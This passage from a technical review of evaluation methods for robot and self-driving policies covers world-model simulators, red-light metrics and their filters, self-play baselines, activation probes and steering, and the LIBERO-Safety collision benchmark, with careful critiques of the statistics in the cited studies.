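Robots are also hard to test safely, because checking whether a robot arm avoids people's hands by putting a hand in its way could injure someone. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested Google DeepMind's robot policies inside Veo, the company's video generator. The policies had learned from demonstrations by experts remotely controlling two-armed robots.

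The researchers first trained Veo further on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. In the closed-loop simulation, the policy chooses movements and Veo generates the result. To create a new situation, the researchers describe a change in words, and an image editor makes that change to a real photograph of the robot's table.

They compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. They then tested the strongest version in simulated scenes edited to include new backgrounds, small and large distracting objects, or unfamiliar objects to handle, and recreated those scenes with real objects to check the predictions. The correlation between predicted and real success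 rates was 0.86, though this is only a rough guide because there were so few types of change. Ranking errors were small. For each type of change, they found the largest real difference in success rate from another type that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order, and these differences averaged 6 percentage points.

For the safety tests, a language model helped select scenes in which the danger depended on what the robot did. The researchers left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over electronics, because a filter can catch those without running the policy. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The simulated robot touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot had to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and it did so without moving them. The researchers recreated both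 scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

This is good evidence that the simulator can find real faults. It doesn't show how many faults the simulator misses, because the researchers reported recreating scenes where the simulated robot had already behaved unsafely. The 1,600 trials don't show this either, because they measured whether the robot completed its task. The simulator also had trouble with small objects and contact, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere. Each simulation lasted only eight seconds.

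In these tests, the simulator only had to stay accurate until the robot started closing the laptop lid on the scissors, so it didn't need to show what happens to the screen. A test in which the robot must notice that something has gone wrong and recover depends much more on whether the simulator can generate failures.

Other robot world models often can't generate failures. *MiraBench* (2026) describes one that was given an instruction saying the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting it. To measure the problem, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the robot's grip, and ran the altered movements to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model trained on the standard data predicted success for 80% of 484 confirmed failures.

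Training on similar failures, along with altered movements that still succeeded, reduced this to 30% in the main test and 38% on average over four training runs. With the same amount of data, a model trained on failures made by altering successful demonstrations distinguished success from failure much better than one trained on failures from a policy's own attempts. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more about the effect of an action when it sees different actions from the same starting point.

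A world model can match a policy's overall success rate and still make these errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, mainly by no longer turning failed grasps into successes. But *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that best matched policies' success rates didn't reliably reproduce how the policies failed or the conditions under which they began to fail.

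A model can also seem to have stopped overpredicting success just because it predicts failure almost every time. On another set of tasks, the model in Xu and colleagues' study predicted success for only 2.5% of the confirmed failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes. Testers therefore need to check a simulator on actions that really succeed as well as on actions that really fail.

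## Red lights that human drivers obeyed

A policy can score well on obeying red lights without having learned to stop for them. A planner that can't see traffic lights can score 99%, and a policy can run fewer red lights just because it has become more reluctant to move. This makes the rule harder to check than it might seem, even though careful drivers nearly always follow it and ordinary driving logs contain so many red lights that testers don't have to generate them.

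### Leaving out the lights the driver ran

In some recorded scenes, the human driver crossed the line on red, or appears to have because the recorded colour is wrong. If the policy also crosses in those scenes, that is weak evidence that it failed to learn the rule.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a filter for such cases in NAVSIM v2, the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes it as

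filter(policy, human) = 1 if the human's score is 0, otherwise the policy's score

The traffic-light score is 0 if the car crosses a stop line on red and 1 if it doesn't. *WA-JEPA* (2026) points out that when the human driver broke a rule in a scene, the filter keeps the scene and cancels only the penalty for that rule. The policy can still lose points there for hitting something.

Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes with red lights. The policy crosses on red in 40 of them, the human driver crosses in 10, and both cross in 8. The filter removes those 8 scenes from the policy's 40, leaving 32 violations. The human driver obeyed the light in all 32, so the policy can't have been matching what the driver did there. The filter applies only to the test scenes. The training recordings may still include drivers who ran red lights, so they need a separate audit.

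Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising policies for labelling errors or for reasonable actions, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. They acknowledge that the filter may hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe. The filter also gives the human driver a perfect traffic-light score by construction, even if the driver ran a light.

The filter can't correct every labelling error. NAVSIM's scenes come from nuPlan, whose software infers the colour of each light from how road users move (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). Traffic moving through the junction indicates green, and vehicles slowing or standing in the approach lane indicate red. If several drivers run a red light, the software may label it green, and their violations go unrecorded. If drivers stop at a green light to let an ambulance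 through, the software may label it red. A policy that drives on then gets a violation, and the filter won't remove it because the human driver stopped.

### A blind planner that scores 99%

In NAVSIM v2, a planner first makes a four-second plan from real camera images. The benchmark then tests the planner on computer-generated views from nearby positions, giving more weight to positions close to where the first plan ended. The simplest planner on the leaderboard uses no camera images and keeps the car's current speed and heading.

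| Planner | Obeyed lights, real images | Obeyed lights, generated views | Stayed on the road, real images | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 99.3% | 98.0% | 42.8% | 11.4 |
| NavFormer | 99.6% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 34.1 |
| SimScale | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 53.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 99.5% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 56.6 |

There are 450 scenes with real images, so the blind planner ran about three red lights. A car already waiting at a red light obeys it by keeping its speed at zero, and a car far from the junction can't reach the line in four seconds. So very few scenes require a planner to react to the light, whereas staying on the road often requires it to steer.

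Choosing harder scenes doesn't necessarily fix this. The original *NAVSIM* removed scenes that the constant-speed planner could handle, which cut that planner's average score from 79% to 22%. But the selection score didn't cover traffic lights, so a scene could count as hard even if its light made no difference.

Cao and colleagues also compared their test with closed-loop simulation across 83 planners and found a strong correlation (R² = 0.8). They had to leave out traffic-light compliance because nuPlan's closed-loop simulator doesn't measure it, so the correlation is no evidence that the test predicts which planners will run red lights.

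### Rewarding a policy for obeying the light

nuPlan's closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. It doesn't cover red lights, so a car that runs one without causing any other problem loses nothing.

In *DriveZero* (2026), Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi tested what happens when training does cover red lights. Their policy learned to drive from scratch by reinforcement learning, without copying human actions. Recordings of human driving supplied only the starting scenes and the goals. The goals may still give the policy some information about how the humans drove, because they are positions that the human driver later reached. If the driver waited at a red light, the goal may be just before the stop line.

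The researchers first gave the policy the colour of the lights as an input, without rewarding it for obeying them. This improved all six nuPlan scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points. They then added a red-light objective to training and counted violations only in scenes where the human driver obeyed the light.

| | Sees the lights | Sees the lights, with red-light objective |
|---|---|---|
| Violations where the human complied | 3.88% | 2.03% |
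| Val14, replayed traffic | 94.29 | 93.08 |
| Val14, reactive traffic | 93.19 | 91.35 |
| Test14-hard, replayed traffic | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Test14-hard, reactive traffic | 85.65 | 82.96 |
| Test14-random, replayed traffic | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Test14-random, reactive traffic | 93.09 | 91.79 |

Violations fell by almost half, but every benchmark score fell too. The researchers say this is because the benchmark doesn't score red lights. That explains why obeying them earned no credit, but not why the scores fell.

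Unnecessary stopping is one possible reason. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the averaged part of the nuPlan score. If the policy lost a fifth of its progress in one scenario out of five and everything else was perfect, the overall score would fall by about 1.25 points, close to the smallest drop in the table. The researchers don't report how often the policy stopped at green lights, so this is a guess.

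Some of the drop may also come from variation between training runs. In the first experiment, a policy that could see the lights scored 88.35 on Test14-hard with replayed traffic. In the second, what appears to be the same configuration scored 84.85. That gap is larger than any drop attributed to the red-light objective, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall in all six scores.

The policy that produced the paper's main nuPlan results has no red-light term in its reward, and it scored higher than a replay of the human's driving in all six settings. A developer who cares only about the nuPlan score has no reason to add the red-light objective and, on these figures, some reason to leave it out.

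### Stopping at green

A cloned policy can also get extra training on traffic lights without reinforcement learning. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to the training of a vision-language-action model that copies recorded drives.

The researchers' first change was to make the model predict whether a light applies to the car, what colour it is, and where the nearest stop line is. They added three tokens, which are slots in the sequence that the model processes, and two small networks that learn to make these predictions from the slots. The correct answers come from the car's existing perception software, so nobody has to label them by hand. The part of the model that plans the path can also use these slots.

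The researchers' second change was to give examples of rare driving up to 15 times the weight of ordinary ones. Hard braking appears in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%, so neither would otherwise contribute much to an averaged loss.

They counted an overshoot when the planned path crossed the stop line at a red light but the human stayed behind it. They counted a false stop when the plan slowed below 1 m/s at a green light but the human kept going.

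| Training | Overshoots at red | False stops at green | Speed error at the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| Plus light and stop-line prediction | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| Plus extra weight for rare driving | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

A policy can reduce overshoots by stopping more often at every light. The researchers also reported false stops, which show whether the policy got worse at green lights as it got better at red ones. If they had reported only overshoots, the new training would have looked like a modest success.

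Here it did. The two percentages come from different sets of frames, so they can't be added directly. But in a mix with equal numbers of eligible red and green frames, the total error rate would rise from 5.25% to 5.35%. By this measure, the policy became more likely to stop but no more accurate about when to stop. A developer might still accept this change, since running a red light is usually more dangerous than stopping at a green one. But false stops cause delays and can lead to rear-end collisions, and green lights may be more common than red ones among the frames where the car is moving.

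The final version did improve in other ways. Its speed at the stop line was closer to the human's, and its average position error over three seconds fell by about 10%. This error fell by the same proportion in scenes without a relevant light or stop line, so that improvement isn't specific to traffic lights.

More data didn't remove the trade-off. With 75% of the training sequences, the new method already had fewer overshoots than plain cloning with all of them, but more false stops. Sudhakar and colleagues don't give error margins, so differences of half a percentage point could be partly noise. The test is also open-loop, so 6.8% isn't the rate at which a car would run red lights.

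The small networks agreed with the perception software about the light's colour 93.7% of the time. As with a probe, this doesn't show that the planned path depends on that information. To find out, a tester could change only the light's colour and see whether the plan changes from stopping to going.

### Giving way without any demonstrations

Before crediting demonstrations with a policy's good behaviour, a tester should find out how a policy behaves without them. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide a useful control in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a policy without human driving data on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive the cars around one another. The reward covered reaching waypoints, avoiding vehicles and the road edge, driving smoothly and not crossing red lights, but included nothing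 for giving way to pedestrians.

In 64 scenes, the researchers placed a pedestrian at the side of the road, waiting to use a crossing. The policy stopped for the pedestrian in 39% of the scenes. When the researchers made the pedestrian walk across in the same scenes, the policy yielded in 85%.

That 85% includes the 14% of scenes in which the policy stopped before the crossing and the 71% in which it drove across behind the pedestrian, which a driving instructor would not call giving way. In the remaining 15%, it drove across in front. The policy's input doesn't distinguish pedestrians from other objects, so a general tendency to avoid moving objects could produce much of this behaviour.

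A cloned policy that yielded in 90% of the same moving-pedestrian scenes would fail only a third less often than this policy. Most of its compliance could therefore have come from avoiding collisions, even if it had learned nothing about crossings from the demonstrations. The 39% and 85% come from one small policy on one city's map, so they aren't general baselines. A tester would need to run the control in the same scenes as the cloned policy.

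The self-play policy also avoided collisions at junctions without appearing to follow the give-way rule. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The side road had a line where drivers must give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though it had priority. The researchers then hid the line from the policy, which changed who gave way in only one scene. A test that counted only collisions would have given the policy a perfect score, even though it showed no sign of using the line.

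The researchers found a similar pattern when they watched recordings of 117 stop sign violations in the CARLA simulator. In 62%, the policy had no other vehicle to respond to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The policy usually stopped when it needed to for traffic, whether or not a sign required it.

This study's reward penalised crossing red lights, so the study isn't a control for them. It does show how a policy can satisfy a red-light measure while breaking the rule. In the training simulator, each red light was a line across the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty.

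Sisask and colleagues found this manoeuvre in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. The rest came from a difference in definitions. The policy had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which its training allowed, but CARLA counts a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the junction by then. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car uses. A tester should count violations the same way, because a detector that checks only the stop line would miss a car that drives around it.

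## Probing a policy for a rule it has not been seen to use

When Yang and colleagues deleted pedestrians from driving images, Alpamayo 1.5 barely changed its plans. The network may have failed to detect the pedestrians, or it may have detected them and planned the same path anyway. The first fault calls for better vision and the second for a stronger link between vision and planning, but the policy's actions look the same in both cases. A probe can help tell them apart because it reads the policy's internal activations. It also leaves the policy unchanged, unlike the traffic-light tokens that Sudhakar and colleagues built into a policy during training.

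For the solid-line rule, a tester would want to know whether the activations distinguish solid lines from dashed ones, whether that information affects the driving, and whether it does so by stopping the car from overtaking. A probe alone provides evidence only for the first, and the other two each need their own.

### Fitting the probe

The tester starts by collecting scenes where the rule's condition holds and scenes where it doesn't, here roads with solid lines and roads with dashed ones. Careful drivers travel on both kinds of road, so this step needs no recorded violations. The scenes should otherwise match, or the probe may learn to detect another difference, such as the presence of streetlights. It is safest to edit each scene so that only the line changes.

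The tester then runs the policy on every scene and records the activations at one layer, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Call this list h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · h + b

The probability that the line is solid is then 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels, while the policy stays fixed. Suppose the probe reads just two activations, h = (2, 1), with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. Then s = 1, and the probe gives a 73% probability that the line is solid.

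The probe is simple because a large network could itself learn to identify the type of line from anything that resembles the original image, so its success would reveal little about the policy.

The last step is to test the probe on new scenes. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen solid-line scene a higher score than a randomly chosen dashed-line one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

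### Ruling out a probe that does the work itself

With 1,024 activations and 500 training scenes, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so good results on the training scenes mean nothing. Results on new frames can also mislead if those frames come from the same junctions as the training frames, because the probe can memorise which junctions have solid lines.

To detect this problem, the tester assigns "solid" or "dashed" to each junction at random and trains a second probe on these random labels. If this probe predicts the random labels of the test frames well, it is recognising individual junctions. Splitting the data so that no junction appears in both the training and test sets should bring its score down to about 50%.

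A second control probes an untrained network with the same design as the policy but random weights. Such a network still preserves a lot of information about an image, so a probe may be able to read the type of line from it. If the probe scores 95% on the trained policy and 93% on the untrained network, training did little to make the type of line easier to read. Jeon and colleagues made a similar comparison by fitting probes to a driving model's raw input as well as to its early and late layers.

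Vision-language-action models need a further comparison, because they start from a model that has already learned from images and text. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined samples of internal components in the robot model π0 and in the vision-language model it was built on. Components with a recognisable meaning were about equally common in both. A probe that finds solid lines in such a policy may be detecting something learned from the internet before any demonstrations.

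The scenes can still contain a confound. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) describes a test of three robot models on videos in which a hazard leads to visible harm. Activity in the models' vision and language components changed most sharply as the harm began, while the components that generate actions responded less. But objects also move suddenly at such moments, and controlling for movement and changes in appearance reduced this effect in the vision and language components to about a third of its original size.

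### A probe that predicts failures

A probe can also be used to predict whether a policy is about to fail. The Structured Representation Probe, which Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) present in *SRP*, takes as input three kinds of activations from a driving policy: those describing other road users, the car's own motion or plan, and the map. It predicts whether the car will collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds.

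The researchers tested it on three policies in the CARLA simulator, with separate routes for training and testing. The strongest method they compared it with on the main benchmark was a monitor that measures only how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed. They also trained a classifier on that monitor's measurements. The table shows the AUC of each method.

| Policy | Changes in plans | Changes in plans, trained classifier | Internal probe |
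|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 | 0.791 | 0.833 |
| UniAD | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.868 |
| VAD | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.853 |

In the main comparison, on DriveTransformer, the internal probe scored 0.833 and the simpler, untrained monitor scored 0.715, but almost two-thirds of that lead disappears when the monitor is also trained. The probe also had the advantage of training on labels for the type of failure. Without them it scored 0.793, about the same as the trained monitor. The probe's lead on UniAD is more convincing.

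A higher AUC doesn't always mean more useful warnings. With alarm thresholds fixed in advance using other routes, the internal probe warned of 44% of DriveTransformer's failures before they happened, while the simpler monitor warned of 60% with slightly fewer false alarms. The internal probe did better on the other two policies.

The labels are a bigger obstacle to checking an unbroken rule, because they come from the policy's own failures in simulation. Clean demonstrations contain no failures, and if the policy never crosses a solid line in the simulator either, the probe has no positive examples to train on. The labels also depend on how the policy responded to each danger. Frames of the policy approaching a parked car count as safe if it then brakes in time, but similar frames count as dangerous if it hits the car. So the probe learns to recognise failures that the policy won't prevent,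 which is useful for a warning system but doesn't show whether the policy has learned a rule.

The probe also seems to depend heavily on activations related to the policy's own motion and planning. On new routes, removing these from the DriveTransformer probe lowered its AUC from 0.807 to 0.716, while removing the map activations lowered it only to 0.794. Liang and colleagues treat such results as showing association, not causation. They mention the kind of control that shuffled labels provide, but report no results from such a control or from an untrained network.

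### Detecting an obstacle and driving into it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, provide the clearest case of a driving model that has the relevant information but underuses it. They tested Alpamayo 1.5 on matched pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. A linear probe on the model's visual activations distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, including some in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

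Alpamayo made some use of the information. At 8 metres, most of its plans braked almost to a stop, but too late. Some of these scenes may have left too little room for any plan to stop in time. A closed-loop test gives stronger evidence. In 24 simulated scenes where Alpamayo had to brake to avoid a car that stopped ahead, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13.

To find out what determined the planned speed, the researchers removed one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it plans, so they also turned a stopped vehicle sideways to see whether the reasoning and the plan would change together. The share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned path got slightly longer, by 0.41 metres. A tester who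 read only the explanations would have concluded that the model had learned to stop.

The model might still have been unable to plan a suitable stop, so the researchers tested this separately. Alpamayo generates a path by gradually refining random numbers. At each step, they added a push away from the obstacle, without changing the model's weights. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position and shape, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In the 24 closed-loop scenes, collisions fell from 13 to none.

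They then replaced the exact position with an estimate read from the model's visual activations. At locations not used to fit these readouts, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% using the exact position. The activations therefore contained enough information to avoid most of the collisions. But the researchers supplied the penalty for hitting obstacles, so the improved driving doesn't show that the model had learned the prohibition.

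Ordinary recordings would barely have revealed the fault. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the model's planned paths hit it. Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required the car to brake.

Robots that move around people and furniture show weaker signs of the same gap. *Act on What You See* (2026) describes a navigation model that took no preventive action, although approaching danger could be decoded from its activations with about 74% accuracy, even at the layer that feeds its action component. The paper concludes that the signal was present but unused. However, the danger labels came from future collisions, so they share some of the problems of labels based on a policy's failures.

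In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), a probe was used to identify which of 18 obstacles was present. It was correct 75.3% of the time using the vision component's output and 61.7% of the time using the input to the action component, compared with about 6% for random guessing. But the tests covered one route with three layouts, so the probe could have relied on the surroundings. According to the paper, the result doesn't show whether the policy uses the information to avoid contact.

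### A safety filter that reads the target

A safety filter for robot arms appears to be another example. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the policy π0.5, which hit objects it had no reason to touch in 48.5% to 95% of episodes, depending on the test. They found an attention head, a component that controls how much the network draws on each part of an image, that reliably focused on the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter uses this head to identify the target, treats all other objects as obstacles, and adjusts the robot's movements to avoid them.

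The experiments support a narrower claim than the title, which suggests that the model already has the information it needs to act safely. The attention head identifies the target, and the policy probably uses that information, since it reaches for the target. A separate vision program finds the other objects, and the filter supplies the rule against touching them. The head could identify the target just as well in a policy with no information about obstacles.

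The amount of attention the head gave the target early in an episode also helped predict whether the robot would complete its task, with an AUC of up to 0.93. An operator could use this signal to decide when to step in, but it predicts task success rather than compliance with a prohibition.

### Changing the activation

To find out whether a policy uses a fact, the tester can change the activations that represent it and see whether the action changes. In the two-number example, the probe's score is s = 1. The smallest change that reverses it is

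h′ = h − 2s w/|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, here 1.25. This turns (2, 1) into (0.4, 1.8), which has a score of −1, so the probe now gives only a 27% probability that the line is solid. The tester puts the new numbers back into the network, runs the remaining layers and looks at the plan. A random change of the same size serves as a control, because any large disturbance might alter the driving.

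Changing the activations a probe reads doesn't always change what the policy does. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that a classifier could tell which of four tasks the robot was doing with 72% accuracy from 20 of the 1,024 activations in one layer of π0.5. When they replaced those 20 with values from a different task, the robot still completed its original task every time in three of five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth. When they replaced all 1,024, it failed every time in four of the five.

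Another of their experiments shows what convincing evidence of use looks like. They replaced the robot's instruction with meaningless filler and changed the activations in one direction, calculated from the difference between the real instruction and the filler.

| What π0.5 received | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, with the task's direction added | 113 of 150 |
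| Filler, with a random direction added | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, with another task's edit | 2 of 150 |

The effect depended on which direction was used, so the policy was responding to the direction's content rather than to the disturbance itself. The same approach failed on one of the five models tested, and the details of the edit had to differ among the other four.

The study's main experiment replaced activations on a larger scale. The researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into its action component while it was running in a different scene. The robot followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. They then inserted activations from each of two tasks into the other on a real arm, which followed the recorded task's movements in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random activations of the same size,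 it did so in one of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues argue that the model's grounding (its link between words and the scene) is intact, and that the fault lies later, in the action pathway. They cite probes with over 99% accuracy, but those probes identified the type of prompt the model had received, not where the objects were. Without the inserted activations, the real arm did reach for the object's new position. The experiment shows that these activations store a movement to a fixed place, but it doesn't show that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

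Häon and colleagues changed individual concepts instead. In each layer they studied, the output is a sum

Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where each wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers and fᵢ(x) is how strongly the current input activates it. They worked out which words each wᵢ made more likely, picked groups related to "slow" or "fast", and set their activations to a constant. In simulation, the "fast" groups made the robot move 28% further per step than the "slow" groups, on average.

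On a real arm, activating "low" produced the lowest movements, while activating "high" or random components had little effect. Activating "slow" reduced the speed of the planned movements, but in that test the arm carried out only the unmodified plans.

This is good evidence that such concepts can influence a robot's motion. It doesn't show that the policy activates "slow" on its own when it should, for example near a person's hand. To check that, a tester would compare the concept's activation with and without a hand nearby, then suppress the concept while the hand is there and see whether the robot speeds up.

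Jeon and colleagues did something closer to this with a driving model. They probed it for its internal predictions of where other cars would go next, then intervened on those predictions. Making the predictions more accurate moved the model's plans towards safer paths, which suggests that it was using them.

### Testing for a prohibition

A policy can use a fact without treating it as a prohibition. In the steering experiments on the real arm, the training data deliberately included high and low movements, and fast and slow ones, so the policy had examples of each alternative to connect to the concept. When demonstrators never break a rule, the policy has examples only of compliance.

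Grant and colleagues also tested π0.5 with an explicit prohibition by adding "do not" to a task description. The robot did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. Robot demonstrations usually show somebody carrying out an instruction, so the policy may have had few or no examples of what "do not" requires. The policy did make at least some use of language, since an empty prompt reduced its success rate from 93% to 6% on tasks where the scene didn't make the goal obvious.

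For the solid line, a tester could use the probe's direction to make the activations indicate "solid" or "dashed" regardless of what is on the road. The results should depend on what the policy uses the information for:

| Use of the information | Behind a tractor, dashed changed to "solid" | Behind a tractor, solid changed to "dashed" | Empty road, solid changed to "dashed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change | No change |
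| Slowing before bends | Overtakes more slowly | Overtakes faster | Drives faster |
| A ban on overtaking | Waits | Overtakes | No change |

The first two columns are binding situations if the opposite lane is clear. The tester uses the empty road to check that the edit doesn't simply make the car more or less cautious. The second column is especially informative because it shows whether the information keeps the car waiting. In the first column, a car might also wait because the edit disrupted its driving, so the tester needs the random change for comparison.

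The policy may have learned the rule even if the second column shows no change, because a network may store the same information in several places. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, 28% to 92% of them made no difference, depending on the model, which they take as a sign that concepts are spread over several features. The edited activations may also be unlike anything the policy normally produces. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, at one layer, only 0.4% of the inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones.

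Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, come closest to such a test for traffic rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a driving planner. This kind of network rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then edited camera images, for example to turn a green light red or add a stop sign, while keeping the car's past motion and route the same. Particular features responded to the edits. When they changed individual features directly, the planned path changed in predictable ways, including how hard the car braked.

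However, their planner's internal features depended heavily on inputs other than the image. Across combinations of images, routes and past motion, the image accounted for 14% of the variation in the features on its own and another 19% in combination with the other inputs. A feature that responds to a red light may therefore affect a car already stopping differently from one travelling at full speed.

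A tester could also check whether the policy connects a solid line and a no-overtaking sign as markers of the same prohibition. The tester would train a probe to distinguish solid from dashed lines, then try it on dashed-line roads with and without the sign. If the probe distinguished these too, and shifting the policy's activations along the probe's direction stopped the car from overtaking in both settings, the policy would probably be representing a ban on overtaking and not just the line markings.

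## Robot arms trained only on collision-free motion

Most of the tests so far relied on whatever driving data was available. In a robot simulator, researchers can also control the training data, so they can test almost directly whether a policy learns a prohibition from demonstrations that never break it. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot-arm policies on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, then tested the policies around obstacles that were missing from those demonstrations.

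### How the demonstrations were made

For each task, a person chose a few key poses instead of steering the arm through the demonstrations. These included the arm's position just before grasping an object and just before putting it down. The poses are defined relative to the object, so they still work when the object is somewhere else. The researchers made five variants of each pose, and a program picked one at random for each stage. A task with four stages therefore has 625 combinations of poses before anything else in the scene changes.

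A motion planner called CuRobo then computed a path through the chosen poses. It knew the exact position and shape of every obstacle, and its path had to satisfy

A(x(t)) ∩ O = ∅ at every time t

where A(x(t)) is the space that the arm and anything it is carrying take up at time t, O is the space the obstacles take up, and ∅ means that the two don't overlap.

The researchers generated 500 candidate demonstrations for each of 40 tasks. People then checked whether each of the 20,000 was valid and safe. They rejected 336 and did not edit any of the paths. The lighting, textures, camera position, layout and the arm's starting position all varied.

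The dataset has no collisions because of how the researchers built it, as with filtered driving clips. But it also contains many binding situations, because obstacles often block the arm's direct route and the planner has to go around them. The policy is therefore trained on examples of obeying the rule when it matters. This makes the test easier than in the solid-line example, where no driver ever met a tractor on a stretch where overtaking was forbidden.

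### What the arms had to do

The benchmark has 75 tasks, divided into five suites with three difficulty levels each and five tasks per level. Four suites test physical safety. The training data cover only levels 0 and 1 of these four, so level 2 is new to the policy. The table shows what changes at each level and how often π0.5, the model with the highest overall success rate, succeeded.

| Suite | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 (withheld) |
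|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects safely | Usual positions, 78.7% | Shifted positions, 59.3% | New orientations, 35.3% |
| Working beside a person | Standard scenes, 84.7% | Person and objects shifted, 88.7% | Reworded instructions, 83.3% |
| Avoiding obstacles on the table | Familiar and still, 58.0% | Moving, 62.7% | New shapes, 56.7% |
| Avoiding objects held in a hand | Familiar and still, 55.3% | Moving, 58.7% | New objects and hand poses, 51.3% |

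"New" only means absent from the fine-tuning data, since π0.5 may have seen similar objects in its earlier training. From level 0 to level 2, its success rate fell only slightly in the two avoidance suites but sharply in grasping.

The fifth suite tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The researchers ran it on two other models, which judged a still image and an instruction without moving an arm, so the results provide no evidence about collisions.

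In the physical suites, the simulator checks for violations at every step. A violation occurs if the arm or anything it is carrying touches a protected object, or if the gripper presses too hard on something delicate, such as a person's hand. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure. Running out of time also counts as a failure, so the success rate doesn't show how often the arm hit something.

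### Nineteen collisions and fifteen

Cui and colleagues report collision rates on the withheld level of the hand-held suite for π0.5, after 50 and after 500 demonstrations per task, and for CuRobo with full information about the scene. The last column is the remainder.

| | Succeeded | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% | 38.7% |
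| CuRobo | 87.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The researchers conclude that more demonstrations make the policy safer, but the difference they measured could easily be due to chance. The standard procedure is to run ten trials on each of this level's five tasks with each of three random seeds. That makes 150 trials per version, so the collision rates correspond to 19 collisions and 15. If the two versions of π0.5 were equally safe, chance would produce a gap of at least four collisions about 58% of the time. The results are compatible with a change in the collision rate between a drop of about ten percentage points and a rise of about five. To reliably detect a true difference of the observed size, the researchers would need around 2,200 trials per version.

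The count of 150 trials isn't certain, because no whole number of successes out of 150 gives a rate of 48.9% or 87.0%. Even with 300 trials per version, chance would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. The trials also reuse the same recorded starting positions, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials would.

The evidence is better for another model, OpenVLA-OFT, whose collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7% with the same increase in data. These percentages are consistent with 300 trials each. If that is how many were run, chance would produce a drop this large less than 1% of the time. More demonstrations of this kind probably reduce collisions, but the π0.5 result doesn't show that.

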